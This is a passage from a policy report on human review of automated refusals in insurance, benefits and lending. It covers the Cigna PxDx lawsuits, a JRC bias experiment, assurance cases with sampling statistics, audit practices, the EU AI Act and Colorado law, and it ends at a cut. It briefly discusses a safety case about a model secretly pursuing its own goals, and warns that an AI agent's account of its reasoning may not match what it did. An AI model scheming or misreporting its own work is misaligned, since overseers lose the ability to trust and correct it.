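The one point on which Drozd weighed evidence was whether PxDx had been used on the plaintiffs' insurance claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary, so Drozd concluded that PxDx had not been used on those three people's claims. He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' legal claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. The remaining legal claims concern how Cigna made its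 decisions.

Two named plaintiffs remain after a third, Abdulhussein Abbas, withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October 2026 and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A similar lawsuit against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses.

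One of the remaining plaintiffs, Randall Rentsch, received a letter indicating that PxDx had been used on his claims, but he says he learned what Cigna was doing only from the ProPublica article. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that people may not know that an automated system has made a decision about them. Naming the system in a letter does not solve this problem if the patient cannot tell what the doctor did.

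### Australia's aged care tool

A reviewer can have all the facts and plenty of time but no authority to change the decision. When Australia launched its Support at Home programme in November 2025, assessors interviewed older people and entered their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool's rules turned those answers into a funding level, which the assessors could not override.

An assessor who thought the level was too low could only suggest that the person ask for a review, which would come after the decision, or adjust the answers until the tool produced a higher level. Adjusting the answers would make the record false and hide the flaw in the rules from anyone studying the data later.

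These rules applied at launch and may have changed during 2026. If assessors can now override the tool, how often they do so and what happens to them afterwards would show whether they have real authority.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how well people who work in banking and human resources do as reviewers when nobody is pressing them to agree, which lawsuits about particular companies cannot show. Its study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by a biased AI.

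A conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, explains the design. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. The first, which stood in for job performance, was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. In the second, which stood in for repaying a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender.

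The team then trained two kinds of AI model to predict how applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. They warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who used a model saw each applicant's characteristics and the model's grade, and could choose either applicant.

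The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. The generic AI biased their choices against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, 60% had said they preferred German applicants, and each country's professionals tended to favour applicants from their own country.

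These reviewers met most of the five conditions. They saw all the information the AI used, had the authority to disagree, and chose before anyone got the job or the loan. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. A reviewer can meet all of them and still share the system's bias or add a different one.

The setup gave the reviewers little reason to resist the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic lending model was right about 92% of the time in the team's tests, compared with 85% for the fair one. Following the generic model's biased advice may have looked like the best way to earn more. Real lenders also have financial targets, which makes the result more relevant to them. In later interviews, 13 volunteers generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

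The experiment measured only discrimination, which is one kind of error. The professionals had to choose one applicant from each pair, whereas a lender can refuse both. They earned only about €4 to €6 on average. They also had no payslips or medical reports to check, so the experiment does not show how well reviewers would do with independent evidence.

The AI's advice was a table of grades, whereas a language model would write a fluent explanation for an underwriter or claims handler. A written explanation could be more persuasive, or could give the reviewer more statements to check against the file. More experiments would help. Kaya and Bogers (2026) point out that few studies compare the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by the two together, even in hiring.

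Gaudeul and colleagues recommend clearer guidance on when to override an AI, monitoring of the decisions that people and AI reach together, and a way for reviewers to justify an override. The last could backfire if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a ten-minute form, because a busy reviewer then has a reason to agree. An operator could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases.

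### How many hours review takes

The time condition depends on how many cases the system refers. Suppose an operator handles 2,000 actions a day, each review takes 15 minutes, and the control refers cases at the same rates as in the 42-case replay, with and without rechecking after relevant changes.

| | Without rechecking | With rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Share referred | 5 of 43 (12%) | 14 of 43 (33%) |
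| Cases referred a day | 233 | 651 |
| Hours of review a day | 58 | 163 |
| Reviewers needed, at six hours of review each | 10 | 27 |

A real insurer's rates could be very different, but the calculation shows how a better control can make review worse. Suppose the operator adds rechecking and keeps its ten reviewers, who have a combined 60 hours a day. To clear every case, they can spend only about five and a half minutes on each. If they keep to 15 minutes per case, they finish 240 a day, and more than 2,000 are waiting by the end of the first five-day week.

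The operator can hire more reviewers or refer fewer cases to them. Tolerances like Fannie Mae's would spare them from checking changes that don't affect the decision. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases, which is a good reason to spend reviewers' time on those cases. Some of their time should also go to cases picked at random, because a case with a silent failure, such as a wrong income figure, may not look ambiguous.

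### Automating approvals only

An agency can also limit the workload by letting software approve cases by itself and sending every refusal to a person. At 15 minutes per claim, the agency that refuses 400 of its 2,000 daily claims would need 100 hours of review a day, instead of 500 hours to review every claim.

This design assigns reviewers to the decisions where a mistake harms the affected person most and the operator is least likely to notice it. It is less suitable for lending, because a loan that someone cannot repay also harms the borrower. Applicants may also learn what the software approves and tailor their answers to it. An operator that automates approvals therefore still needs to check a random sample of them.

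Cigna describes PxDx as a process that speeds up approvals and sends possible refusals to a doctor, which is close to this design. UnitedHealth describes a similar process, except that coordinators make the approvals. The lawsuits are about whether the doctors in these arrangements really decide, and the design loses most of its value if they don't.

Suppose that 40 of the agency's 400 daily refusals are wrong.

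| How reviewers work | Wrong refusals they stop | Wrong refusals that still go out |
|---|---|---|
| They read the evidence and catch 60% of errors | 24 | 16 |
| They mostly confirm and catch 10% | 4 | 36 |
| They confirm everything | 0 | 40 |

The last row can also apply to careful reviewers if all 40 errors come from a fault like the misread wages and the reviewers do not see the payslips.

Even without pressure from managers, reviewers can drift towards confirming the software's refusals. In this example the software is right about 360 of the 400 refusals, so a reviewer who agrees every time is right 90% of the time. After a few weeks of mostly correct refusals, reading each file closely can feel like a waste of effort.

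Human review that only confirms the system's decision can be worse than no review. A patient who believes that a doctor has studied her case may be less likely to appeal, and the operator may drop other checks because it thinks the review already serves as one.

The share of refusals that reviewers change does not show how well they catch errors. Suppose two agencies each use software that refuses 400 people a day. At the first agency, four of those refusals are wrong and reviewers catch all four. At the second, 40 are wrong and reviewers catch four. Both agencies' reviewers change 1% of refusals, but the second agency still wrongly refuses 36 people a day.

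To tell the two apart, an agency could secretly add some refusals it knows to be wrong to the cases under review, provided none can reach a real claimant. If it planted 20, the first agency's reviewers should catch nearly all of them and the second agency's reviewers about two. The agency could also have reviewers record their own decision on some cases before they see the software's.

The operator also has to define "refusal" broadly. If a patient asks for 30 days of nursing care and the system approves 10, it may record an approval even though it refused two-thirds of the request. Repeated requests for documents can also amount to a refusal. If the system does not record these outcomes as refusals, no person will review them.

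A backlog can also undermine human review. Some operators may be tempted to let the software issue a refusal if nobody has reviewed it by the deadline, which would leave the people who had waited longest without any human review.

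## What an assurance case would have to show

An assurance case is a structured argument that lets outsiders check whether an operator's safeguards work, such as a control at the point of execution or a qualified person responsible for every refusal. It links a top claim about the system to sub-claims, and each sub-claim to evidence. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have written assurance cases for decades, usually calling them safety cases.

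*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact, such as a test result, that establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. "We reviewed 300 refusals and found no errors" is evidence. It supports the claim "fewer than 1% of our refusals are wrong" only if the 300 were a random sample and the reviewers could recognise an error.

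A defeater is a doubt that would undermine the argument, for example that staff picked the 300 easiest files. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each defeater with its likely impact, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. An outsider can then see which doubts the operator considered and why it dismissed some of them.

### Six sub-claims for a benefits agency

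Suppose the benefits agency that makes 2,000 decisions a day and refuses 400 claims wants to write an assurance case. Its top claim could be: "With the current software and rules, fewer than 2% of our refusals are wrong. If a new fault appears, we will find it within 30 days and restore the people it harmed." The agency would need to show that:

1. Every refusal that takes effect has passed through the control.
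2. The control uses current facts, rules and authority.
3. The control stops planted faults that nobody tuned it on.
4. Random re-decision shows how many refusals are wrong.
5. The agency finds a new fault within the stated time.
6. The agency can find and restore everyone affected, and has rehearsed doing so.

Re-deciding a random sample of cases supports the 2% figure directly, but only for refusals the agency has already issued. Evidence about the control gives reason to expect next month's refusals to be no worse. Detection and restoration limit the harm if that expectation is wrong.

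The agency has to revisit the case whenever the system changes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs a certification scheme for AI agents. In July 2026 it sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess a system, including a new model version, a new data source and a different approval threshold.

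### Every refusal passes through the control

To establish this, the agency has to start from what happened outside the system, such as letters posted and payments stopped, and match each one to an entry in the control's log. The log alone is not enough, because it lists only the refusals that reached the control.

Some refusals produce no letter, so the agency should also account for every claim it received. Suppose 40,000 claims arrive in a month. The agency pays 31,900, refuses 7,980 with a matching entry in the log and is still working on 80. That makes 39,960, so 40 claims are unaccounted for. Someone may have closed or lost them without any decision passing through the control. The agency can compare all its records this way, so it does not need a sample.

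One defeater is a set of records that is genuine but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, the software had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Nobody had tampered with the records, but they were evidence only about the part of each page that the software had read.

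Their remedy is to note on each important record whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. For the agency, such a note might show that the printing contractor's list of refusal letters omits notices sent online.

### The control uses current facts, rules and authority

The agency can test this on a copy of the system. Testers approve a refusal, change one thing before the refusal letter goes out, and check whether the control blocks the letter. They might correct a wage, replace the income rule or withdraw an official's authority to sign. In Zabolotnii's design, an approval lapses if the context, the rules, the software component, the input or the output changes, so a thorough test would change each of these in turn.

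A test copy does not have the backlogs of the real system, so staff should also check live refusals. They could take 300 at random and compare the facts the control used in each case with everything that claimants, employers and doctors had supplied by the day of the refusal. If an AI agent prepared the refusal, staff should check what the agent retrieved and did rather than its account of its reasoning. AIUC warns that such accounts are unverified and may not match how the system reached its result.

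Suppose none of the 300 refusals relied on an outdated fact. If 1% of all refusals did, the chance of drawing 300 without finding one would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a shorter calculation to surgeons who report no complications. After *n* operations without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, as long as *n* is above 30. By the same rule, the agency would need to check about 3,000 refusals and find none that relied on an outdated fact to support a rate below 0.1%.

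This sub-claim would fail if evidence had reached the agency but not the control. Suppose 40 of the 400 people refused each day sent in a relevant document during the previous week, and a quarter of those documents are still waiting to be scanned when the refusal letter goes out. Ten refusals a day would then rest on outdated facts, and staff would notice only if they started their checks from the post room's record of what arrived.

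### The control stops faults it was not tuned on

Testers plant a fault by putting a deliberate mistake into a test case, then check whether the control stops it. The agency could plant a monthly wage recorded as weekly, another person's death record or an overlooked request for a hearing. It must make sure no resulting refusal can reach a real claimant.

The test results mean little if the people who built the control also chose the faults. Zabolotnii's gates stopped every fault in the set used to improve them, but missed about a quarter of the relevant faults that another company's AI model had written. The agency should therefore have someone who has not seen the control write the faults. It should also freeze the control before the test and record the score before repairing anything. After any repairs, it needs a new set of faults, because the old set can only confirm that the repairs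 worked.

A large number of planted faults can be misleading too. An early version of Zabolotnii's study reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies, made by repeating a single template twenty times for each type of fault. Zabolotnii rebuilt the set as 174 distinct cases, and the first run on the new set exposed seven faults that the gates did not cover.

If the control stops all 60 of 60 distinct faults, it probably misses fewer than 5% of faults like those, by the rule for surgeons. The testers can infer little about the share of real faults it would miss, because they do not know how often each kind occurs. The test also needs sound cases, because a control that held every refusal would catch every planted fault but leave hundreds of people a day waiting for an answer.

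### Random re-decision shows how many refusals are wrong

If new reviewers decide 300 randomly chosen refusals again and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to four wrong refusals a day.

| Errors found in 300 refusals | Best estimate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

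An agency that promises an error rate below 2% can therefore show that it kept its promise if it finds no more than one error in a sample of 300. If it finds two, it may still have kept the promise, but it needs a larger sample to show this.

The limits in the table assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they miss 30% of errors, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of only about 1.4%. The agency can estimate how many they miss by adding to the sample some refusals it knows to be wrong.

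An agency can also obtain an error-free sample by sampling repeatedly. If 1% of its refusals are wrong and it draws ten separate samples of 300, there is about a 40% chance that at least one contains no errors. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to give an illusion of rigour. The agency can guard against this by publishing its sampling plan in advance and reporting every sample it draws.

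Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues worked on a government pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score bids for public contracts. Past scores varied between reviewers, so nobody could say which were correct. The top claim in the assurance case was that the new process was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. The pilot team did not train the system on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers.

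A benefits agency might need a comparison like this for questions such as whether someone is well enough to work. But being no worse than officials is a weak standard if officials are often wrong. If officials wrongly refuse 10% of such cases and the software 9%, the software meets the standard but still wrongly refuses many people, so the agency should report both rates.

Measuring small differences also requires large samples. Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong, whether officials or software made them. To have an 80% chance of showing that the software's error rate is at most one percentage point higher, the agency would have to re-decide about 11,000 refusals by officials and 11,000 by software.

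### The agency finds a new fault within 30 days

The wage fault affects 0.5% of decisions. If the agency re-decides 20 random cases a day, it has a 95% chance of finding the fault within 30 days. By then it has wrongly refused 300 people, compared with 1,800 after 180 days. That assumes reviewers always recognise the fault. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 850 cases and 43 days, and the agency wrongly refuses 430 people in that time.

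A rarer fault takes longer to find but harms fewer people each day, and the two effects cancel out. The number of people harmed by the time the agency has a 95% chance of having found the fault is therefore about

3 × *D* / (*m* × *r*)

where *D* is the number of decisions a day, *m* is the number that staff re-decide and *r* is the share of faulty cases they recognise.

| Decisions re-decided a day | Days to find a fault in 0.5% of decisions | People harmed by then | People harmed if reviewers recognise 70% |
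|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 600 | About 860 |
| 20 | 30 | 300 | About 430 |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | About 140 |
| 200 | 3 | 30 | About 43 |

By checking 20 cases a day, the agency can promise to find a fault within 30 days only if the fault affects at least 0.5% of decisions. A fault in 0.05% of decisions would take 300 days to find. A fault at either rate would harm about 300 people before the agency found it, so the agency could state its promise as a number of people as well as a number of days.

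The calculation assumes that a reviewer who finds one faulty case realises there are others. This is not obvious at an agency that already makes isolated mistakes. If 2% of its refusals are wrong for unrelated reasons, a sample of 20 decisions a day includes one of these mistakes about every 12 days. A misread wage could look like another isolated mistake, so someone has to trace the cause of every error the reviewers find.

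Automated alerts might not catch the wage fault. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, recommends that AI financial products have automated monitoring for anomalies in usage, error rates or latency. These alerts are worth having, but the wage fault changes neither usage nor latency. It changes the recorded error rate only if the system compares its wage figures with an independent source.

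The agency can collect direct evidence by holding unannounced drills. It adds cases with an invented fault to the reviewers' sample, at the rate a real fault would appear, and measures how long the reviewers take to report it. AIUC proposes a similar measure for banks, the time needed to "detect, contain, reverse, or reconcile" erroneous actions.

### The agency can find and restore everyone affected

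A restoration rehearsal tests what the agency would do after discovering a fault. An outsider invents a fault, such as "in March, the system misread wages from one payroll company", and works out which past refusals it would have affected. The agency's staff receive only the description of the fault and have to find the affected people, calculate what the agency would owe each of them and prepare the payments.

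Suppose the invented fault affected 200 people. Staff find 190 of them, have working contact and bank details for 171 and calculate the right amount for 162. The agency has then shown that it could correctly pay 81% of the people affected. The most common obstacle, affecting 19 people, was a lack of working contact or bank details, which the agency can try to fix before a real fault occurs.

The search for affected people deserves the most careful test, because the agency cannot tell when it has missed someone. Wells Fargo, for example, missed more than 200 wrongly refused customers in its first count. An execution control that records the inputs to each decision makes the search easier, since staff can look up every refusal that used the faulty data. But if the agency deletes those records after a year, it cannot find anyone it refused earlier.

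The rehearsal should also measure how long a payment takes to arrive, because one that arrives after a household has run out of savings may be too late to restore the household to its earlier position.

The agency can test its contact details with ordinary mail and its payment process with refunds it already owes, but it cannot rehearse by sending 200 people letters about a mistake that never happened. After a real fault, a record of who received what, and when, is better evidence than any rehearsal.

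Even a perfect rehearsal would not show that the agency can return a lost home. The sub-claim should therefore list what the agency promises to put right, such as missed payments, interest, borrowing costs and incorrect records held by other organisations. The case should also list the losses the agency cannot reverse. For those, the agency must prevent the wrong refusal or correct it before the loss occurs.

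### What existing checks cover

Operators can already buy or carry out several kinds of check. Most provide evidence for part of an assurance case, but their sellers benefit when customers treat them as more than that.

In model validation, a bank's specialists test whether a model performs as expected. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides this work into examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes and monitoring it over time. Comparing outputs with outcomes is valuable, but for credit the outcomes exist only for loans the bank made.

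The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, but a wrong refusal can harm an applicant without noticeably costing the bank. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The wage fault would probably fall outside it because it is a simple arithmetic error. Much validation is internal, so there may be no outside seller involved, but the bank's own staff can still have reasons to want a profitable model approved.

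**Control audits over a period.** In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, an accountant tests whether a company's controls operated over several months. This is good evidence that the company used the controls in practice. But if the accountant checks 40 refusals and finds an official's signature on all of them, up to about 7% of all refusals could lack one. The signatures also do not show that the refusals were right. The company usually chooses and pays the accountant.

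ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the rules that certifiers must follow. Under these rules, each certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. An insurer with a certificate therefore cannot present its claims system as certified.

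Certifiers return at least once a calendar year and recertify the organisation in the third year. A fault that begins just after one visit could run for months before the next. The rules do require the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to affected people to the responsible part of the management system. Certifiers earn fees from the organisations they certify, but they may not sell those clients consulting on AI management or carry out their internal audits.

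The Joint Research Centre notes that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the EU's AI Act must focus on risks to individuals. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly says that the goals of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires.

**Third-party AI audits.** An outside auditor could test all six sub-claims if its contract and access allowed it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An audit by an outside firm using a different AI model would still get a low grade if it relied on logs that the software's supplier could edit.

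They also model a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, in which a human team uses a second agent and the provider's logs. They calculate that this audit surfaces only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The calculation assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, and that the internal team reports a fault 60% of the time. Whatever those two values are, the audit finds no faults in half of the fault types they consider.

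External auditors accredited by AIUC examine a system's controls, while AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and its advice partly goes against that interest. It says that certification is not the same as assurance, and that relying on a few assurance providers can create false confidence.

Armilla AI (2025), a company that arranges insurance for AI, announced an insured performance warranty for a loan model that the lending platform MKIII offers to credit unions. The warranty pays for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold. The insurers lose money if they misjudge the model, which gives them a reason to test it properly.

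However, the warranty is meant to protect lenders. A credit union can verify its loss when a borrower defaults, but not when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid. Armilla also says the guarantee removes the need for a lengthy pilot, during which a credit union could have measured its wrong refusals. The announcement is marketing by the seller and does not state the threshold.

An insurer could write a different warranty that paid applicants whenever random re-decision showed that the lender had wrongly refused them. The insurer would then have a financial reason to care about wrong refusals, and few lenders have such a reason now.

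| Practice | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model validation | The accuracy of a model where outcomes are known | Refused loans, and faults in simple rules or agents |
| Control audit over a period | That a control kept operating | Whether the refusals were right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the organisation has a system for managing AI | Whether a particular claims system works |
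| Third-party AI audit | Any of the six sub-claims within its scope | Whatever the contract or the available evidence excludes |
| Insured warranty | That someone will pay the lender if accuracy falls | Wrongly refused applicants |

### Paper compliance

An operator could produce an assurance case that looks convincing but changes nothing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the organisation had already decided. Standards may not prevent it. The 2011 edition of the ISO/IEC standard for assurance cases, since replaced, required a claim, an argument and evidence, but set no requirements for their quality.

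People who write a case for their own system are also likely to look for evidence that it works. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case did not define "severe harm", and questioned the premise that a misaligned model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. No stealth was involved in 2012 when a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

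The reviewers could find these weaknesses because DeepMind had published its reasoning. Publishing a case opens an operator to the same kind of criticism, which is a good reason to require it. The agency's case would also be harder to fake than a general statement about safety, because it includes tests that can fail. For example, reviewers might take 70 days to report a planted fault rather than 30.

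### Small operators

The review of DeepMind's case took six people about four person-months in total. A small credit union could not afford that every year, although a case about a single loan model should need less work. American supervisors already expect less of small banks. The Federal Reserve aims its guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks, repeats that small community banks need not validate their models every year.

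Sampling is harder for small operators because the number of cases needed depends on how rare the fault is, not on the operator's size. Suppose a lender makes 20 decisions a day and re-decides two of them. It needs 300 days to find a fault that affects 0.5% of its decisions, and about 30 people will have been harmed by then.

If 50 such lenders use the same software, they can pool their samples. Together they would re-decide 100 cases a day and find a shared fault in about six days. By then it would have harmed about 30 people across the 50 lenders, whereas lenders working separately could harm about 1,500 people before finding it. The vendor is well placed to organise this, but it would be reporting faults in its own product, so the lenders or their supervisor should hold the results. Pooling does not help with a fault that only one lender has.

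AI tools may reduce the work of reviewing the documents. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives instructions for using a language model to look for weaknesses and defeaters in an assurance case. But several models may miss the same problems. By Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula, ten reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent reviewers, and adding more at that correlation cannot raise the figure above two.

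### Auditors who depend on their clients

According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the audited organisation pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. An auditor who reports too many faults may lose the next contract.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that audit firms avoid depending on a single client for a material share of their revenue and keep their auditing separate from consulting. It also suggests public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. These rules reduce the pressure on an auditor, but the client still decides whom to hire.

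A supervisor could instead choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on all operators. Public inspectors already work in a similar way. The US health department's inspectorate drew its own random sample of insurers' refusals, so the insurers chose neither the reviewers nor the cases. A supervisor may also want to avoid embarrassing results, especially if it approved the system, so outsiders should still be able to inspect the evidence.

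### Faults nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only the faults they think of, but they can estimate how many kinds they have missed. Suppose two teams separately list the ways the agency's system could fail. One team lists 40 and the other 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 faults, so its list of 30 may cover about half of all faults, which suggests a total of about 60. The two lists together contain 50 different faults, which leaves about ten that neither team thought of.

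The true number is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. The agency can make the lists more varied by asking claimants, welfare advisers and former staff to contribute, and by adding faults that have occurred elsewhere, such as Equifax's fixed date.

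Re-deciding a random sample of cases can find a fault that is not on any list, because the reviewer only has to notice that the outcome is wrong. This check fails when reviewers apply the same mistaken rule as the system. If Australian officials had re-decided Robodebt cases by averaging annual income, they would have confirmed nearly every debt. At least some of the reviewers should therefore come from outside the agency and work from the statute and the claimant's payslips, not the agency's manual.

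## What laws and supervisors require operators to show

Some legal duties concern the whole system, such as managing its risks, documenting it and validating it. Others concern a single decision, such as giving notice and reasons, correcting the file or having a person review the result. In the United States, for example, an agency must hold a hearing before it stops someone's welfare.

If a benefits agency's system reads monthly wages as weekly ones, a duty to validate the system could reveal the fault before the agency refuses anyone, but only if that duty covers simple arithmetic. A duty to state the income figure in each letter lets a claimant spot the mistake in her own case, but the agency may then correct her file without checking whether thousands of others have the same problem.

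An operator can meet both kinds of duty and still lack the evidence an assurance case needs. That evidence would show whether every refusal passes through the operator's control, how many refusals are wrong, how quickly the operator finds a new fault and whether it can restore the people affected.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies its main duties to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use.

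| Use | High-risk under Annex III | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score | Detecting financial fraud |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health cover | Car and home insurance, and private insurers' decisions on claims |
| Public support | Judging eligibility for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and granting, cutting, ending or reclaiming them | Support that is not essential |
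| Triage | Ranking patients for emergency care | Most other ranking of patients, though medical-device rules may apply |

Only the entry on credit makes an exception for fraud detection. A model like the one that selected Dutch childcare benefit cases could therefore be high-risk under the entry on public support if an authority used it to judge eligibility or reclaim money.

The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer how to produce outputs, and a recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people. On that reading, the Act would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, nor would it cover the wage fault if it were in an ordinary eligibility program. A listed system can also fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. The European Commission has published draft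 guidelines on classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must manage the system's risks, document it, state its accuracy and build it to log events automatically. The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. After release, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs.

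The operator must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell affected people that it uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on internal governance. Public bodies and the operators of listed credit and insurance systems must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use the system. In the assessment, they must state what they will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.

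Under the Act, the operator's main duty regarding individual decisions is to explain significant adverse ones when the people affected ask. Those people have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These duties would produce useful evidence, but with large gaps:

- **Coverage.** The logs record what the system did. The operator does not have to match them against the letters it posted and the payments it stopped.
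- **Wrong refusals.** The provider must state accuracy figures, but nobody has to re-decide a random sample of refusals. For credit, the accuracy figures may rest only on loans that lenders made.
- **Detection delay.** A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The Act sets no limit on how long it may take to become aware.
- **Restoration.** A provider that finds its system in breach must repair, withdraw or disable it. The Act does not require anyone to find the people it wrongly refused and pay them.

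The six-month minimum for logs is also short compared with how long silent failures last. If the agency kept only six months of logs and found the wage fault after a year, it would have to search old case files to identify roughly the first 1,800 people affected.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The 2024 text of the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design is significantly changed. It gives public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

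Until December 2027, people in the EU must rely mainly on older laws, including the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment extended those limits to some credit scores.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required operators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and review each system every year. An operator that discovered discrimination would have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days. Anyone who received an adverse decision would have been entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

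The state never put that law into practice. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the change as a shift towards transparency and individual rights. The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, although the firm noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

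Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an operator to give notice before it uses software that will materially influence a decision about credit, insurance, healthcare, public benefits or certain other matters. A prominent public notice is enough. If the outcome is adverse, the operator has 30 days to send a plain description of the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then ask for the software's name and version and the sources of the data, correct wrong data, and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The operator must keep records for three years.

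The law covers more kinds of software than the EU's. It applies to computation that uses personal data to produce a score, recommendation or other output, so it can cover software that follows fixed rules. But it excludes fraud prevention, which could put a system like MiDAS outside it. The exclusion would probably also cover the filter that led Wells Fargo to freeze more than a million customers' accounts.

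The exemptions for insurance and healthcare are wider still. An insurer counts as complying if it is subject to an earlier Colorado law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. The newer law's main duties also do not apply to health insurers, or to most doctors and hospitals in the state, except when they make decisions about employment. The newer law lists public benefits as a covered field, but it defines the operator as "a person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor more easily than a state agency. Of the five uses, lending is the one it most clearly still covers, and federal law already requires notices there.

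### What Colorado's draft rules would add

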